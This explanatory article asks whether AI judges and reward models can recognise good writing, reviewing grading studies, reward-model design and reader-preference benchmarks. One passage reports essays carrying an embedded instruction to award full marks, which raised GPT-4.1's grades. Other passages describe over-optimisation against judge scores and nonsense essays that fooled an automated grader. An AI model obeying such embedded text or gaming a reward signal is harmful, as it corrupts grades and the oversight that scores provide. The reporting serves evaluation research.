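# Can AI judges tell good writing from merely plausible writing?

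## What is a learned judge, and what would it take for one to recognise good writing?

A learned judge is an AI model trained to score or compare pieces of work. Such models now grade essays, rank stories and rate arguments. They also supply the training signal for other AI models on tasks with no answer key. They appeal mostly because they are far cheaper and much faster than expert readers. It is less clear whether they recognise good work or only work that resembles it.

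Suppose two students write essays on whether a city should make its buses free. Both write clean, well-organised prose. Essay A argues that free fares mostly attract people who would otherwise have walked or cycled, so a city that wants fewer cars should spend the same money on running buses more often. Essay B explains that free buses would have benefits and drawbacks, that these would affect different groups differently, and that each city should weigh its own circumstances. Everything in essay B is true, but the reader learns nothing from it. Essay A may be wrong, but it gives the reader a claim to use or dispute.

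In *How to Write Usefully*, the essayist Paul Graham describes statements like those in essay B as no doubt correct, but says they "tell the reader nothing". A useful claim is as strong as it can be without becoming false. For example, it is true that Pike's Peak is somewhere in Colorado, but it is more useful to say that it is near the middle of the state, and false to say that it is in the exact middle. The claims in essay B are as vague as "somewhere in Colorado". Essay B is an example of plausible work, which has the surface marks of quality (fluency, structure, confidence) but little correct or new substance.

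### How a learned judge reaches a verdict

The easiest way to get a learned judge is to ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to evaluate a piece of writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the model scores a single response, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a reference answer to mark against, which suits factual questions better than essays, since two good essays on the same topic need not resemble each other. The instructions usually include a rubric, a written list of criteria.

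Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a well-known pairwise prompt. It asks the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its comparison briefly, and then output A, B or C, where C means a tie. It also tells the model to ignore the length and order of the responses. Prompt writers include these warnings because judges are known to have such biases.

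A reward model is a learned judge whose score developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. In the standard design, developers take a language model and replace its usual output, the next word, with a single number. They then show it many pairs of responses to the same request, each with a label for the response that a person preferred. The person never gives a score. The scores have to come out of the comparisons, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results:

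$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(s_B - s_A)}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two essays. If the reward model scores essay A at 2 and essay B at 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

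The warning about absolute measurement follows from the formula. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 2 has meaning only relative to other scores. The labels are relative too. Lambert points out that the "chosen" response in a pair is often not correct in any global sense, only better than the alternative. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, add that the usual procedure gives annotators no way to reject both. A reward model trained only on pairs of essays like B would learn which of two empty essays people prefer.

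*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what the formula also assumes about people. It assumes that each response has one fixed true value, that each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. On this reading, the 73% is a share of annotators and doesn't measure how strongly any of them feel. If a quarter of readers thought essay A was the best thing they had read all year, and the rest mildly preferred the safer essay B, the formula would give A the lower score. That seems a real drawback for anyone looking for unusual work.

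Sun and colleagues raise another difficulty, which probably matters more. They contrast a public leaderboard of 130 chatbots, built on more than 1.7 million comparisons, with the data for a typical reward model, in which each response appears in only one comparison. Repeated comparisons can establish how strong a chatbot is, but a single comparison reveals very little about an essay. The reward model therefore has to learn from thousands of pairs which features tend to go with winning, and score new essays by those features. If careful arguments and tidy paragraphs usually appear together in the training pairs, the model cannot learn from the labels alone which of the two led to the preference.

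A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one that takes exactly two responses and writes out its reasoning about them before judging, so that it can spend more computation on a harder pair. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a judge to write a rubric for a conversational request, or its own solution to a maths or coding problem, and then evaluate both candidates against what it wrote. A generative judge does not have to reason first. For *LitBench*, a test of judges on short stories, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained one generative model to write a rationale before choosing the better story and another to output only the letter of the better story.

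### What a program can check

Some kinds of work can be checked without a learned judge. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the correct one. A proof checker confirms that every line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by the rules of logic. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, uses the term "verifiable reward" for a signal that comes from a program rather than from a person or "another neural network that can be fooled". A confident tone does not help a wrong answer pass such a check. But the program checks only what its author specified, so code can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers.

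A verifier is any procedure that decides whether an output is good, so the term covers both learned judges and unit tests. Some verifiers fall between the two, such as the outcome reward model Lambert describes, which is trained on solutions already marked right or wrong. Its training labels come from an answer key instead of someone's taste, but it is still a learned model, and its predictions can be wrong on new problems.

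Most writing can't be checked against a correct answer. Lambert illustrates this with two competent poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots given the same request. He compares asking which poem is better, which no program can settle, with asking "Who is the president of the United States?"

One approach is to break the judgement into smaller ones. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) starts from a learned verifier that gives a single yes-or-no verdict on whether a response satisfies its instructions, and notes that this loses a lot of information when a response meets some requirements and misses others. It instead uses a checklist, with a separate verdict on each item and partial credit for the items that pass. This works for requirements such as "takes a position on bus fares" or "stays under 800 words". The checklist can also include "tells the reader something new", but the same model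 still has to judge whether the response does so, which is the hard part.

### Four meanings of "good"

People who test judges against human opinion mean at least four different things by good writing, and a judge may be reliable on one and poor on another.

Writing is accurate when its claims are true. Whether essay A is accurate depends on what happens to walkers, cyclists and drivers when a city drops its fares, which a reader can't learn by studying the prose, however closely.

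Writing can be well made, with clear sentences, apt words and no clichés. Chakrabarty and colleagues get labels for this quality from professional editing. They take paragraphs written by an AI model and revised by an expert, with scores from 1 to 10 for each version, and treat the revised version as better. The revision improves a paragraph's craft, but it will not usually turn an empty paragraph into a surprising one.

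Writing can be good in the sense that readers like it. Fein and colleagues take their labels from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a shared prompt, and they count the story with more upvotes as the winner. Upvotes measure readers' enjoyment, which is sensible for short stories but might be a poor guide to the quality of an essay on transport policy.

Writing can also be insightful. By Graham's test, useful writing is true and bold, and tells people something important that at least some of them didn't know. Writing can easily be novel without being important. *The Shape of the Essay Field* (Graham, 2025) gives the example of an essay about a particular model of car, which would teach readers something most people don't need to know. More awkwardly, whether an essay is insightful depends on when it is written. Elsewhere, Graham suggests that an essay explaining natural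 selection would have been the best one written in 1844 but would impress nobody now.

The text of an essay does not settle whether the essay is insightful. A judge would also have to know what the intended readers already believed, have some sense of which questions matter to them, and be able to tell whether the new claim is true. Language models have some chance of doing this. They have been trained on more text than any human examiner has read, and might recognise that an argument about bus frequency is standard among transport planners when a tired teacher would not. But a reward model learns to use this knowledge in its scores only if the training labels reflect it, and annotators will mark a stale idea as fresh if they have not seen it before.

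### How researchers measure a judge

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) divides the traditional tests of a judge into those that check its choices between two responses and those that check its scores against ratings from people or a stronger model.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the piece that the human label marks as better. Random guessing would score 50% on average. The measure also works for a judge that only gives scores, since the piece with the higher score counts as its choice.

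Rank correlation compares two whole orderings and gives a number from -1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings), with 0 meaning no relation. The usual version is Spearman's, which *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists among the standard measures. It takes the difference between each piece's two ranks, squares it, and adds up the squares, so one large misplacement lowers the score more than several small ones.

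Inter-rater agreement is how closely human raters agree with each other. Raw agreement overstates this, because two people who mark at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If two teachers each pass half of a set of essays, they would be expected to agree on 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, they have achieved 30 of the 50 percentage points possible above chance, so kappa is 0.6.

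Disagreement among readers limits how high a judge can score. If 75% of readers prefer one essay in each pair, and each label comes from one reader picked at random, a judge that always chooses the majority's favourite would still score only 75%. Two random readers would agree with each other on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). A judge can therefore match individual readers more often than they match one another by guessing the average preference well, without any special insight into writing.

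### Three abilities that one number can hide

Suppose ten essays have an agreed order from best to worst, and a judge reproduces it except that it swaps the best and third-best essays. The judge would give a single prize to the wrong essay, even though its rank correlation with the agreed order is 0.95 and it gets 42 of the 45 pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 93%.

This judge is good at grade separation, which means putting a mixed set of work in roughly the right order from weak to strong. It has failed at selection at the top, or picking out the few best pieces from many competent ones. A teacher grading a class mainly needs grade separation, but an editor with four hundred fluent submissions needs selection at the top, as does a developer who has a model write many drafts and keeps only the highest-scoring one. Average accuracy over all pairs does not show where in the quality range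 the errors fall. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on reward models that use rubrics, therefore measures accuracy separately among high-scoring and low-scoring responses. It argues that the high end matters most when another model learns from the score.

A judge in that position also needs a score that keeps tracking quality while a model learns to raise it. In training, a model produces drafts, the judge scores them, and the model shifts towards whatever scored well. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to essays that announce their structure, the drafts will do so more and more, whether or not this helps readers. Over-optimisation means raising a judge's score past the point where real quality stops rising or begins to fall.

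Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, not score them exactly. That is a modest requirement for a fixed set of essays, but during training the set keeps changing as the model being trained moves towards kinds of text that the judge may never have seen. Lambert gives a related reason for collecting human preferences on outputs from the model in training or its close relatives, since models differ in their writing habits. Even then, the labels cover only drafts the model had written by the time they were collected, and high accuracy on those drafts is weak evidence of accuracy on the ones it will produce after a few thousand more rounds of training.

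## How well do AI graders separate strong essays from weak ones?

Researchers have trained computers to grade school essays since the 1960s. Education Week (1995) traces the idea to Ellis Page, who taught high school English in the early 1950s and noticed that the maths teachers did not take home a box of papers every weekend. By 1966 he was describing a method of grading by counting. He used "trin" for a quality that a reader cares about, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something a computer can measure that tends to go with it, such as the share of an essay's words that are not on a list of common words.

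His program, Project Essay Grade, combined about thirty proxes, weighted so that their total matched human readers' grades as closely as possible. Open Oregon's *Robo-Grader* reports a correlation of 0.71 with the human grades on both the first and second sets of essays, so the proxes accounted for about half of the variation in the grades (0.71² is 0.50). By the 1990s, according to Education Week, a revived version could score essays more reliably than a handful of human judges.

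A writer can produce the features a program measures without the qualities they are meant to indicate. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares grading by such features to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, when interior decorators can buy books by the foot. He recalls that defenders of automated grading used to reply that only expert writers could fool the programs. In 2014 he and three undergraduates tested this claim with a program that generated pages of nonsense from one to three keywords. One of its essays claimed that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction".

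Perelman submitted 38 such essays to a practice site for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, where a program called e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. The theatre essay was one of 16 that got a 6, and none scored below 4. Length helped a great deal, since 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words.

Researchers at the company behind e-rater responded with a detector for this kind of nonsense. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) acknowledge that it addresses just one type of gaming. Perelman objected that no student would bring his generator into an exam, but students could easily memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. He also pointed out that the updated e-rater still gave many of the flagged essays good scores.

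A language model processes the whole text in order rather than relying on a fixed list of proxies, and a teacher can give it the same rubric that human examiners use, with no graded essays to learn from. It would very probably give the theatre essay a low mark, although none of the 2026 studies below tested this. But because it follows instructions, students can cheat in a new way, by writing instructions to the grader into their essays. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to each of 100 Estonian school essays telling the grader to award full marks. GPT-4.1, which had no instructions to guard against this, raised its scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27.

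### Estonia's school-leaving essays

The main experiment by Karjus and colleagues used essays from the 2024 trial of Estonia's digital school-leaving exams, 781 from ninth grade and 764 from twelfth. Two human assessors had marked each essay in nine categories, giving 0 to 3 points in each. The researchers gave language models the official rubric and asked them to score one category at a time, so that the score for spelling could not affect the score for argument.

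On the ninth-grade essays, the best of five models was on average 2.66 points out of 27 away from the mean of the two assessors. The models did worse on the twelfth-grade essays, where the better of the two tested was 3.35 points away and GPT-4.1 was 4.97 points away, mostly because it scored too generously. A stricter prompt lowered its average overscoring only from 4.68 points to 4.27.

Human assessors disagree a lot too. In the real 2024 twelfth-grade exam, 8.5% of the essays needed a third assessor because the first two were more than 30% apart, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher score. Karjus and colleagues therefore also checked how often a model's total fell within the range of the human scores. It did for 46% to 68% of ninth-grade essays and 36% to 55% of twelfth-grade essays, depending on the model. They conclude that the models always stayed within the human range, which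 these figures contradict.

The range can also be wider than the gap between the two assessors' totals. The researchers added up the lower of the two human scores in every category to get the bottom of the range, and the higher scores to get the top. If one assessor gives 2 for vocabulary and 1 for syntax, and the other gives 1 and 2, both totals are 3, but a model's total would count as within range anywhere from 2 to 4. Overall, the models' errors were close in size to the disagreement between human assessors in some categories, such as vocabulary, and clearly larger in others.

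An updated version of Page's method did at least as well as the language models in the categories it could score. For punctuation, it used only three features, all counts of corrections suggested by software, and its errors were smaller than the language models'. Part of this advantage came from scoring in fractions, since the human average was often a fraction and the language models could give only whole points.

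None of these measures shows directly whether the models put the essays in the right order.

### Similar ordering, very different marks

Suppose one teacher marks every essay 200 points lower than another on a 1,000-point scale. They rank the essays identically, and their marks have a correlation of 1, but many students would pass with one teacher and fail with the other. Exam researchers call this difference in strictness "severity".

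In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how severely twelve language models grade essays, with the hypotheses and analysis rules fixed in advance (pre-registration). Each model scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 essays in English.

On the Brazilian essays, all twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the marks they gave differed widely. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than the humans did and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, although the two models' correlations were 0.50 and 0.53. On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient models were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, while the two trained human markers differed by about 1%. A group of eleven markers will usually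 include more extreme ones than a group of two, but Sunkavalli found that even after allowing for this, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'.

Severity also changes when a company updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, a drop of 13% of the scale. An update to Amazon's Nova Lite raised their scores by 125 points. A school that changed versions over the summer could easily mistake a drop in scores for a decline in its students' writing.

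One remedy is to have people mark a sample of essays, then adjust every model score by the difference between the model's average and theirs. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 essays and a pass mark of 600. Before the adjustment, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order of the essays, so it can't fix cases where the model ranked them wrongly. Having the model score each essay several times and averaging the results made the scores more stable, but they were still wrong.

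The English essays give the clearest evidence because two trained people marked each one independently. Depending on the set of essays, the best model's correlation with one marker was between 0.51 and 0.69, while the other marker's was between 0.62 and 0.77. On most sets, the best models were somewhat worse than a second trained person at ordering the essays, though on one set a model did better (0.69 against 0.62).

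Language models seem to separate strong essays from weak ones better when they give one overall mark. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five models that anyone can download. They measured agreement with human marks using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The best model reached 0.60 on overall scores for American school essays, but no model got above 0.32 on essays by English learners that needed separate scores for six traits. The models were especially harsh on grammar and conventions, and this bias was consistent enough that a small sample of human marks could often detect it.

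### How the average error can fall while the ordering stays random

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found that experienced human markers gave essay scripts fairly similar marks but hardly agreed on which scripts were better. They started with 60 scripts, some written by students and the rest by AI models, each containing five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five markers scored each script out of 100. Any two markers differed by 6.84 marks on average, and the average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054.

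The researchers set aside five scripts as examples and had five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark the other 55. They also averaged the models' marks to form a committee. The committee's marks were 13.42 away from the human average with no guidance, and 12.86 away with the marking scheme the human markers had used. When the models also saw the five examples, which ran from weak to strong and included their human marks, the error fell to 3.16, less than half the typical gap between two human markers. But the committee's rank correlation with the human average was 0.088 with no guidance, -0.044 with the marking scheme and 0.034 with the examples added, and none of these can be distinguished from zero.

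Five invented essays show how this can happen.

| | Human average | First marks | After adding 14 | After squeezing | Same mark for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 62 | 46 | 60 | 64 | 66 |
| Essay 2 | 64 | 64 | 78 | 70 | 66 |
| Essay 3 | 66 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Essay 4 | 68 | 40 | 54 | 62 | 66 |
| Essay 5 | 70 | 58 | 72 | 68 | 66 |
| Average error | | 14 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Rank correlation | | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

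The grader's first marks are too low, too spread out and in an order unrelated to the human one. The grader then sees examples of human marks, which centre on 66 and are rarely far from it. It adds 14 to every mark, which cuts the average error from 14 to 6.4. It then shrinks each mark's distance from 66 to a third of what it was, which cuts the error to 3.2. Neither change alters the order of the essays, so the rank correlation with the human marks stays at zero. Giving every essay a 66 without reading any would produce an even lower error.

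The physics models changed similarly. Their average mark rose from 52.4 without guidance to 64.0 with the examples, close to the human average of 66.3. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from 11.0 to 4.3, below the human figure of 6.1.

The human marks were too unreliable to show whether the models can order essays by quality. Yeadon and colleagues put the reliability of a single marker at 0.035, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. By the standard formula for pooling markers, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.15. Even a judge that knew the true quality of every script would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.4 (the square root of 0.15) with that average. With 55 scripts, each measured correlation is also uncertain by roughly 0.26 in either direction, so a fairly good judge could easily have looked useless on this test.

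The marks also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the scale, compared with about 18% for the human scores in Sunkavalli's Brazilian sample. Essays that differ more are easier to rank, which probably explains part of the contrast between the two studies.

The same models did well on physics work with a clearer target. Their rank correlations with human markers were 0.61 to 0.69 on university exam questions, even without the official solutions, and 0.84 to 0.91 on scientific plots. The exam answers came from older AI models, so real students' answers might be harder to mark. On school and textbook questions, supplying a false solution raised the committee's average error from 12.7% to 31.6% of the available marks but only lowered its rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.77, so its ranking still mostly matched the human markers' ranking.

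### Choosing between two essays

Comparative judgement replaces the marking scale with many comparisons between pairs of essays, usually made by several judges. A model like Bradley-Terry then turns the results into a score for each essay. No More Marking, an organisation that runs these assessments for schools, reports that comparative judgement is much more reliable than marking against a scheme.

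One reason is that a judge's severity doesn't affect which essay they prefer. The two teachers who were 200 points apart would choose the same essay from every pair. Judges also don't have to remember what a 64 looked like hours earlier. But comparative judgement can't create agreement where people disagree about which essay is better, as the physics markers apparently did.

When a language model compares two essays, its choice can depend on which one comes first. No More Marking had a version of Claude from October 2024 make 398 comparisons between stories by ten-year-olds, then swapped the order of the stories in each pair. Swapping them changed 23% of the decisions, and the model tended to prefer the second story. Across more than 37 million human decisions, people chose the story on the left 51% of the time. These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a person can also change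 their mind at random without favouring either side. If all the model's changes favoured the second story, it would have chosen that position about 61% of the time overall, still a much larger bias than the human one.

A developer can run each pair in both orders and call it a tie when the answer changes. That removes the advantage of coming second, but it leaves nearly a quarter of the pairs without a verdict, probably including many of the close ones. The model also changed 75% of its original decisions when the prompt included two invented experts who favoured the weaker story. Newer models may well be more consistent, but anyone who plans to use one can easily repeat the swapping test.

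### Finding the rare bad essay

Weak essays are harder to separate from strong ones when almost all the essays are acceptable. Suppose 20 essays in a batch of 1,000 are poor. A judge that catches 90% of the poor essays and wrongly flags only 5% of the others will flag 18 poor essays and 49 acceptable ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are false. Its accuracy is about 95%, lower than the 98% it would get by never flagging anything.

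*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well AI judges, and the paid online workers a company would otherwise hire, identify poor outputs among long texts written by language models, where such outputs are becoming rarer. Both groups found this difficult, though the AI judges did better overall. Panels of the strongest models also agreed more closely with the developers' own careful judgements than panels of cheaper models did.

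### What a school grade leaves out

A grade combines several qualities, and a judge can agree with it without assessing every one of them well. In the Estonian ninth-grade rubric, spelling, punctuation and formatting account for 9 of the 27 points, vocabulary and syntax for 6, and content and structure, including the title, the use of sources and the argument, for 12. The final exam score gives more weight to content, but a grader that detected only good language could still get a respectable correlation with the total. Page's program had also correlated respectably with essay grades, without understanding the arguments.

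*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam, using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o broadly agreed with the human examining committee about style and language. But it gave very high marks for legal reasoning in which the committee had found many errors, and it barely distinguished much better answers from much worse ones. The test covered only one exam and an older model, but it is informative because it compares marks for style and reasoning separately, while a total score combines them.

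The Estonian rubric has no separate category for originality, and essay B about free buses, from which a reader learns nothing, might score rather well on it. Karjus and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays using the rubric as guidance and then grade them. It gave full marks to 19. No human assessor marked these essays, so the result doesn't show that they were excellent. The researchers take this as a sign that the rubric describes features a model can produce on demand. They suggest treating exam scores as a measure of performance on a narrow task under time pressure, not of how deeply a student thinks.

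An exam can reasonably reward a seventeen-year-old who works out a standard argument about bus fares and presents it clearly, because that is what the examiners asked for. An editor would turn down the same essay because transport planners already know the argument.

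## Can AI judges pick the writing that readers like most?

Some websites record ratings or votes from people who read essays and stories for pleasure, without a marking scheme. Several tests have compared AI judges with preferences like these, and the results seem to conflict. In a blog's essay contest, an AI ranking of 57 entries had a correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. On WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of paired texts, fourteen language models picked the text that people preferred only 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

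### The Astral Codex Ten contest

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander runs a yearly review contest on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 people could review anything except a book, and the finalists included reviews of a private school and of instant mashed potatoes. There were 141 entries, according to *Non-Book Review Contest*, a page from an archive of the blog. Readers rated the entries from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them, and the ratings narrowed the field to 13 finalists.

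In *What if self-promotion didn't matter anymore?*, the blogger Philosophy bear (2026) proposed using the contest to test AI judges because anonymous entries leave little room for self-promotion. He can recognise grandmaster-level chess without being able to play it. If language models are similarly better at recognising good work than producing it, they could search unread writing for pieces that deserve an audience.

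In *I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, Philosophy bear reported the results of giving pairs of essays to two language models, the small and cheap Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus. The model scored both essays in each pair from 0 to 10. The prompt defined 5 as a typical, competent entry, reserved 8 or more for essays that "genuinely surprised" the judge, and gave almost no other criteria. Each essay was paired with ten others, appearing first in five pairs and second in five, and its final score was the average of its ten scores.

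As in comparative judgement, the judge can measure each essay against a rival. But Philosophy bear asked for scores instead of a winner, because the simple choices in his first attempt lost too much information and depended too much on the order of the essays.

He then averaged the two models' rankings. The combined ranking correlated at 0.76 with the readers' ranking and put four of the sample's five finalists in its top five. A random ranking would do that well about once in 16,000 tries. The fifth finalist, a review of taking part in phase I clinical trials, came 19th. Philosophy bear suspects that the blog's many medical readers liked it more than other people would.

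The readers' ranking is also a bit unreliable, because each essay's average depends on who happened to read it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten used the decimals in each essay's average to work out how many people had rated it. A review of the invented language Toki Pona averaged 6.65789473684211, which is 253/38, so it probably had 38 ratings. One extra rating of 1 would have moved the review down four places.

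Philosophy bear adjusted for this by assuming about 32 ratings per essay and a reliability of 0.5, which raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.80. The 0.80 figure follows if 0.5 is the correlation between one reader's rating and the average that thousands of readers would give. On that assumption, the AI ranking predicts the long-run average about as well as the mean rating of five random readers. The AI ranking costs about 50 cents an essay, much less than finding five people to read each one.

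### Reasons to doubt the 0.76

Philosophy bear used only essays under 8,000 words. The first and second prize winners were longer than that, and the third-prize winner had withdrawn theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* (2025) lists ten other finalists, and the sample includes only five of them. The result for the top five is impressive, but the sample leaves out most of the essays that readers liked best.

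The readers' ranking was also incomplete. Alexander released exact average ratings only for the top 50 runners-up, so Philosophy bear knew only a range of places for 27 of the 57 essays. The five finalists belonged in places 1 to 5, two honourable mentions in places 6 and 7, and twenty of the lowest-rated essays in places 38 to 57. Philosophy bear estimated the correlation that would make the known places and ranges most likely. The method is reasonable, but it can't show whether the judges ordered the five finalists correctly.

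A bug in the program that split the contest document into essays caused more trouble. The program relied partly on headings, and it joined some essays together and cut others short. Philosophy bear noticed only when he asked Opus to defend a low score and found that the file contained four essays. He had Opus look for similar files, found 14 bad ones, which included all of his outliers, and reran those essays. He later found and dropped two more. Fixing the bug was clearly right, and any garbled files still in the sample would probably lower the correlation. But he found the bug while looking into a disappointing score, and people tend to check results less carefully when they like them.

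He also added Opus, and then averaged the two models, after seeing earlier results. The average did much better than either model alone, which may well be because the two models make different mistakes. But a researcher who tries several versions and reports the best will usually overstate how well that version would do next time.

The models may also have seen the contest results in training, since the results had been public for months. Philosophy bear thinks this is unlikely because automated programs couldn't reach the essays. But the finalists may be an exception, because the blog publishes them as separate posts, and the second-place review drew 712 comments. A model that had seen any of the entries would most likely have seen the finalists, which could have helped it put four of them in the top five.

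Even without these problems, 57 essays is a small sample, so by the usual approximation the true correlation could be from about 0.6 to 0.85.

Testing AI judges on a contest before its results are out would settle the question of training data. Philosophy bear planned to do this with the next contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Choose Book Review Finalists 2026* (2026) invited readers to rate that contest's 162 entries by June 15. In August, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) was still releasing finalists, and the final vote had not yet taken place. No results from the repeat test seem to be public yet.

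### Upvoted stories on Reddit

LitBench is a much larger test, with 2,480 pairs of short stories by people on Reddit. To make the upvotes a fair comparison, Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least ten upvotes and excluded pairs with similar counts. Older posts have had longer to collect upvotes, so in every pair the story with more upvotes is the one posted later. Stories with more upvotes also tended to be longer, so the researchers removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time.

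These steps made a large difference to the reward models. A small model trained on about 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test. Another, trained on more than a million pairs with that rule but without balanced lengths, reached 70%, mostly by preferring the longer story.

The researchers also tested ten language models that had no special training for the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the upvotes on 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 got 71%, while GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 all got about 70%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1 mini scored between 63% and 68%, and the two smallest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, got 60% and 58%.

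After training on 43,827 pairs of older Reddit stories, standard reward models and a generative one that outputs only a letter both reached 78% accuracy. A version that wrote a rationale first reached 72%, so explaining the choice doesn't seem to help. With this training, a fairly small model can predict Reddit readers' preferences better than a much larger model can without it.

### Converting a correlation into a share of pairs

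Philosophy bear reports a rank correlation and Fein and colleagues report pairwise accuracy, so it isn't obvious which judges did better. The two measures can be converted under a normal model, which assumes that the judge's scores and the readers' scores follow bell curves and tend to rise together in a straight line. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation, $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the underlying scores, and $P$ is the chance that the judge puts a random pair in the same order as the readers, then:

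$$r = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right), \qquad P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A rank correlation of 0.76 gives an $r$ of 0.775. The arcsine of 0.775 is about 0.887 radians, and dividing by π gives 0.282. Adding 0.5 gives 0.782, or about 78%.

So the AI ranking would order about 78% of the contest pairs correctly, the same as the trained reward models on LitBench and slightly better than the best untrained judge. The range from 0.6 to 0.85 corresponds to ordering 71% to 83% of pairs correctly, so these results are roughly consistent.

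The two figures are not directly comparable. The contest figure covers all pairs, including essays with almost the same rating, while Fein and colleagues removed close pairs, which should make their test easier. But Philosophy bear averaged ten scores from each of two models, which gives a steadier result than judging a pair of stories once in each order. Upvotes may also be a noisier measure of what readers like than ratings on a ten-point scale. These differences could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured how large they are.

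### WritingPreferenceBench

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could recognise better writing without relying on obvious errors. They had 20 AI models write responses to creative requests, then removed about 15% of the responses because they contained serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original writing good enough to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable writing, and 1 meant formulaic writing.

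The researchers then chose 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The texts in each pair differed by at least one point in score but not by much in length. In a typical English pair, one text had scored 3 and the other 2, so the judge's task is close to telling good writing from plausible writing.

The study tested Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and six models from ByteDance, the company behind much of the research. It also tested seven reward models, which averaged 58.2%. Four of these only output a score, while the other three, from the RM-R1 family, write out their reasoning before choosing.

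| Judge | English pairs right | Chinese pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen prompted models, average | 55% | 52% |
| Four score-only reward models, average | 52% | 53% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 57% | 50% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 63% | 63% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 73% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative quality may require explicit reasoning. They give 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models, but that is the English score of the best one, RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B. The three they tested average about 65% over both languages, and one of them is barely above chance in Chinese. Prompted models with more reasoning ability did no better than the others, and Fein and colleagues found that writing a rationale lowered accuracy. RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B probably did well more because of something particular to its training than because of reasoning in general.

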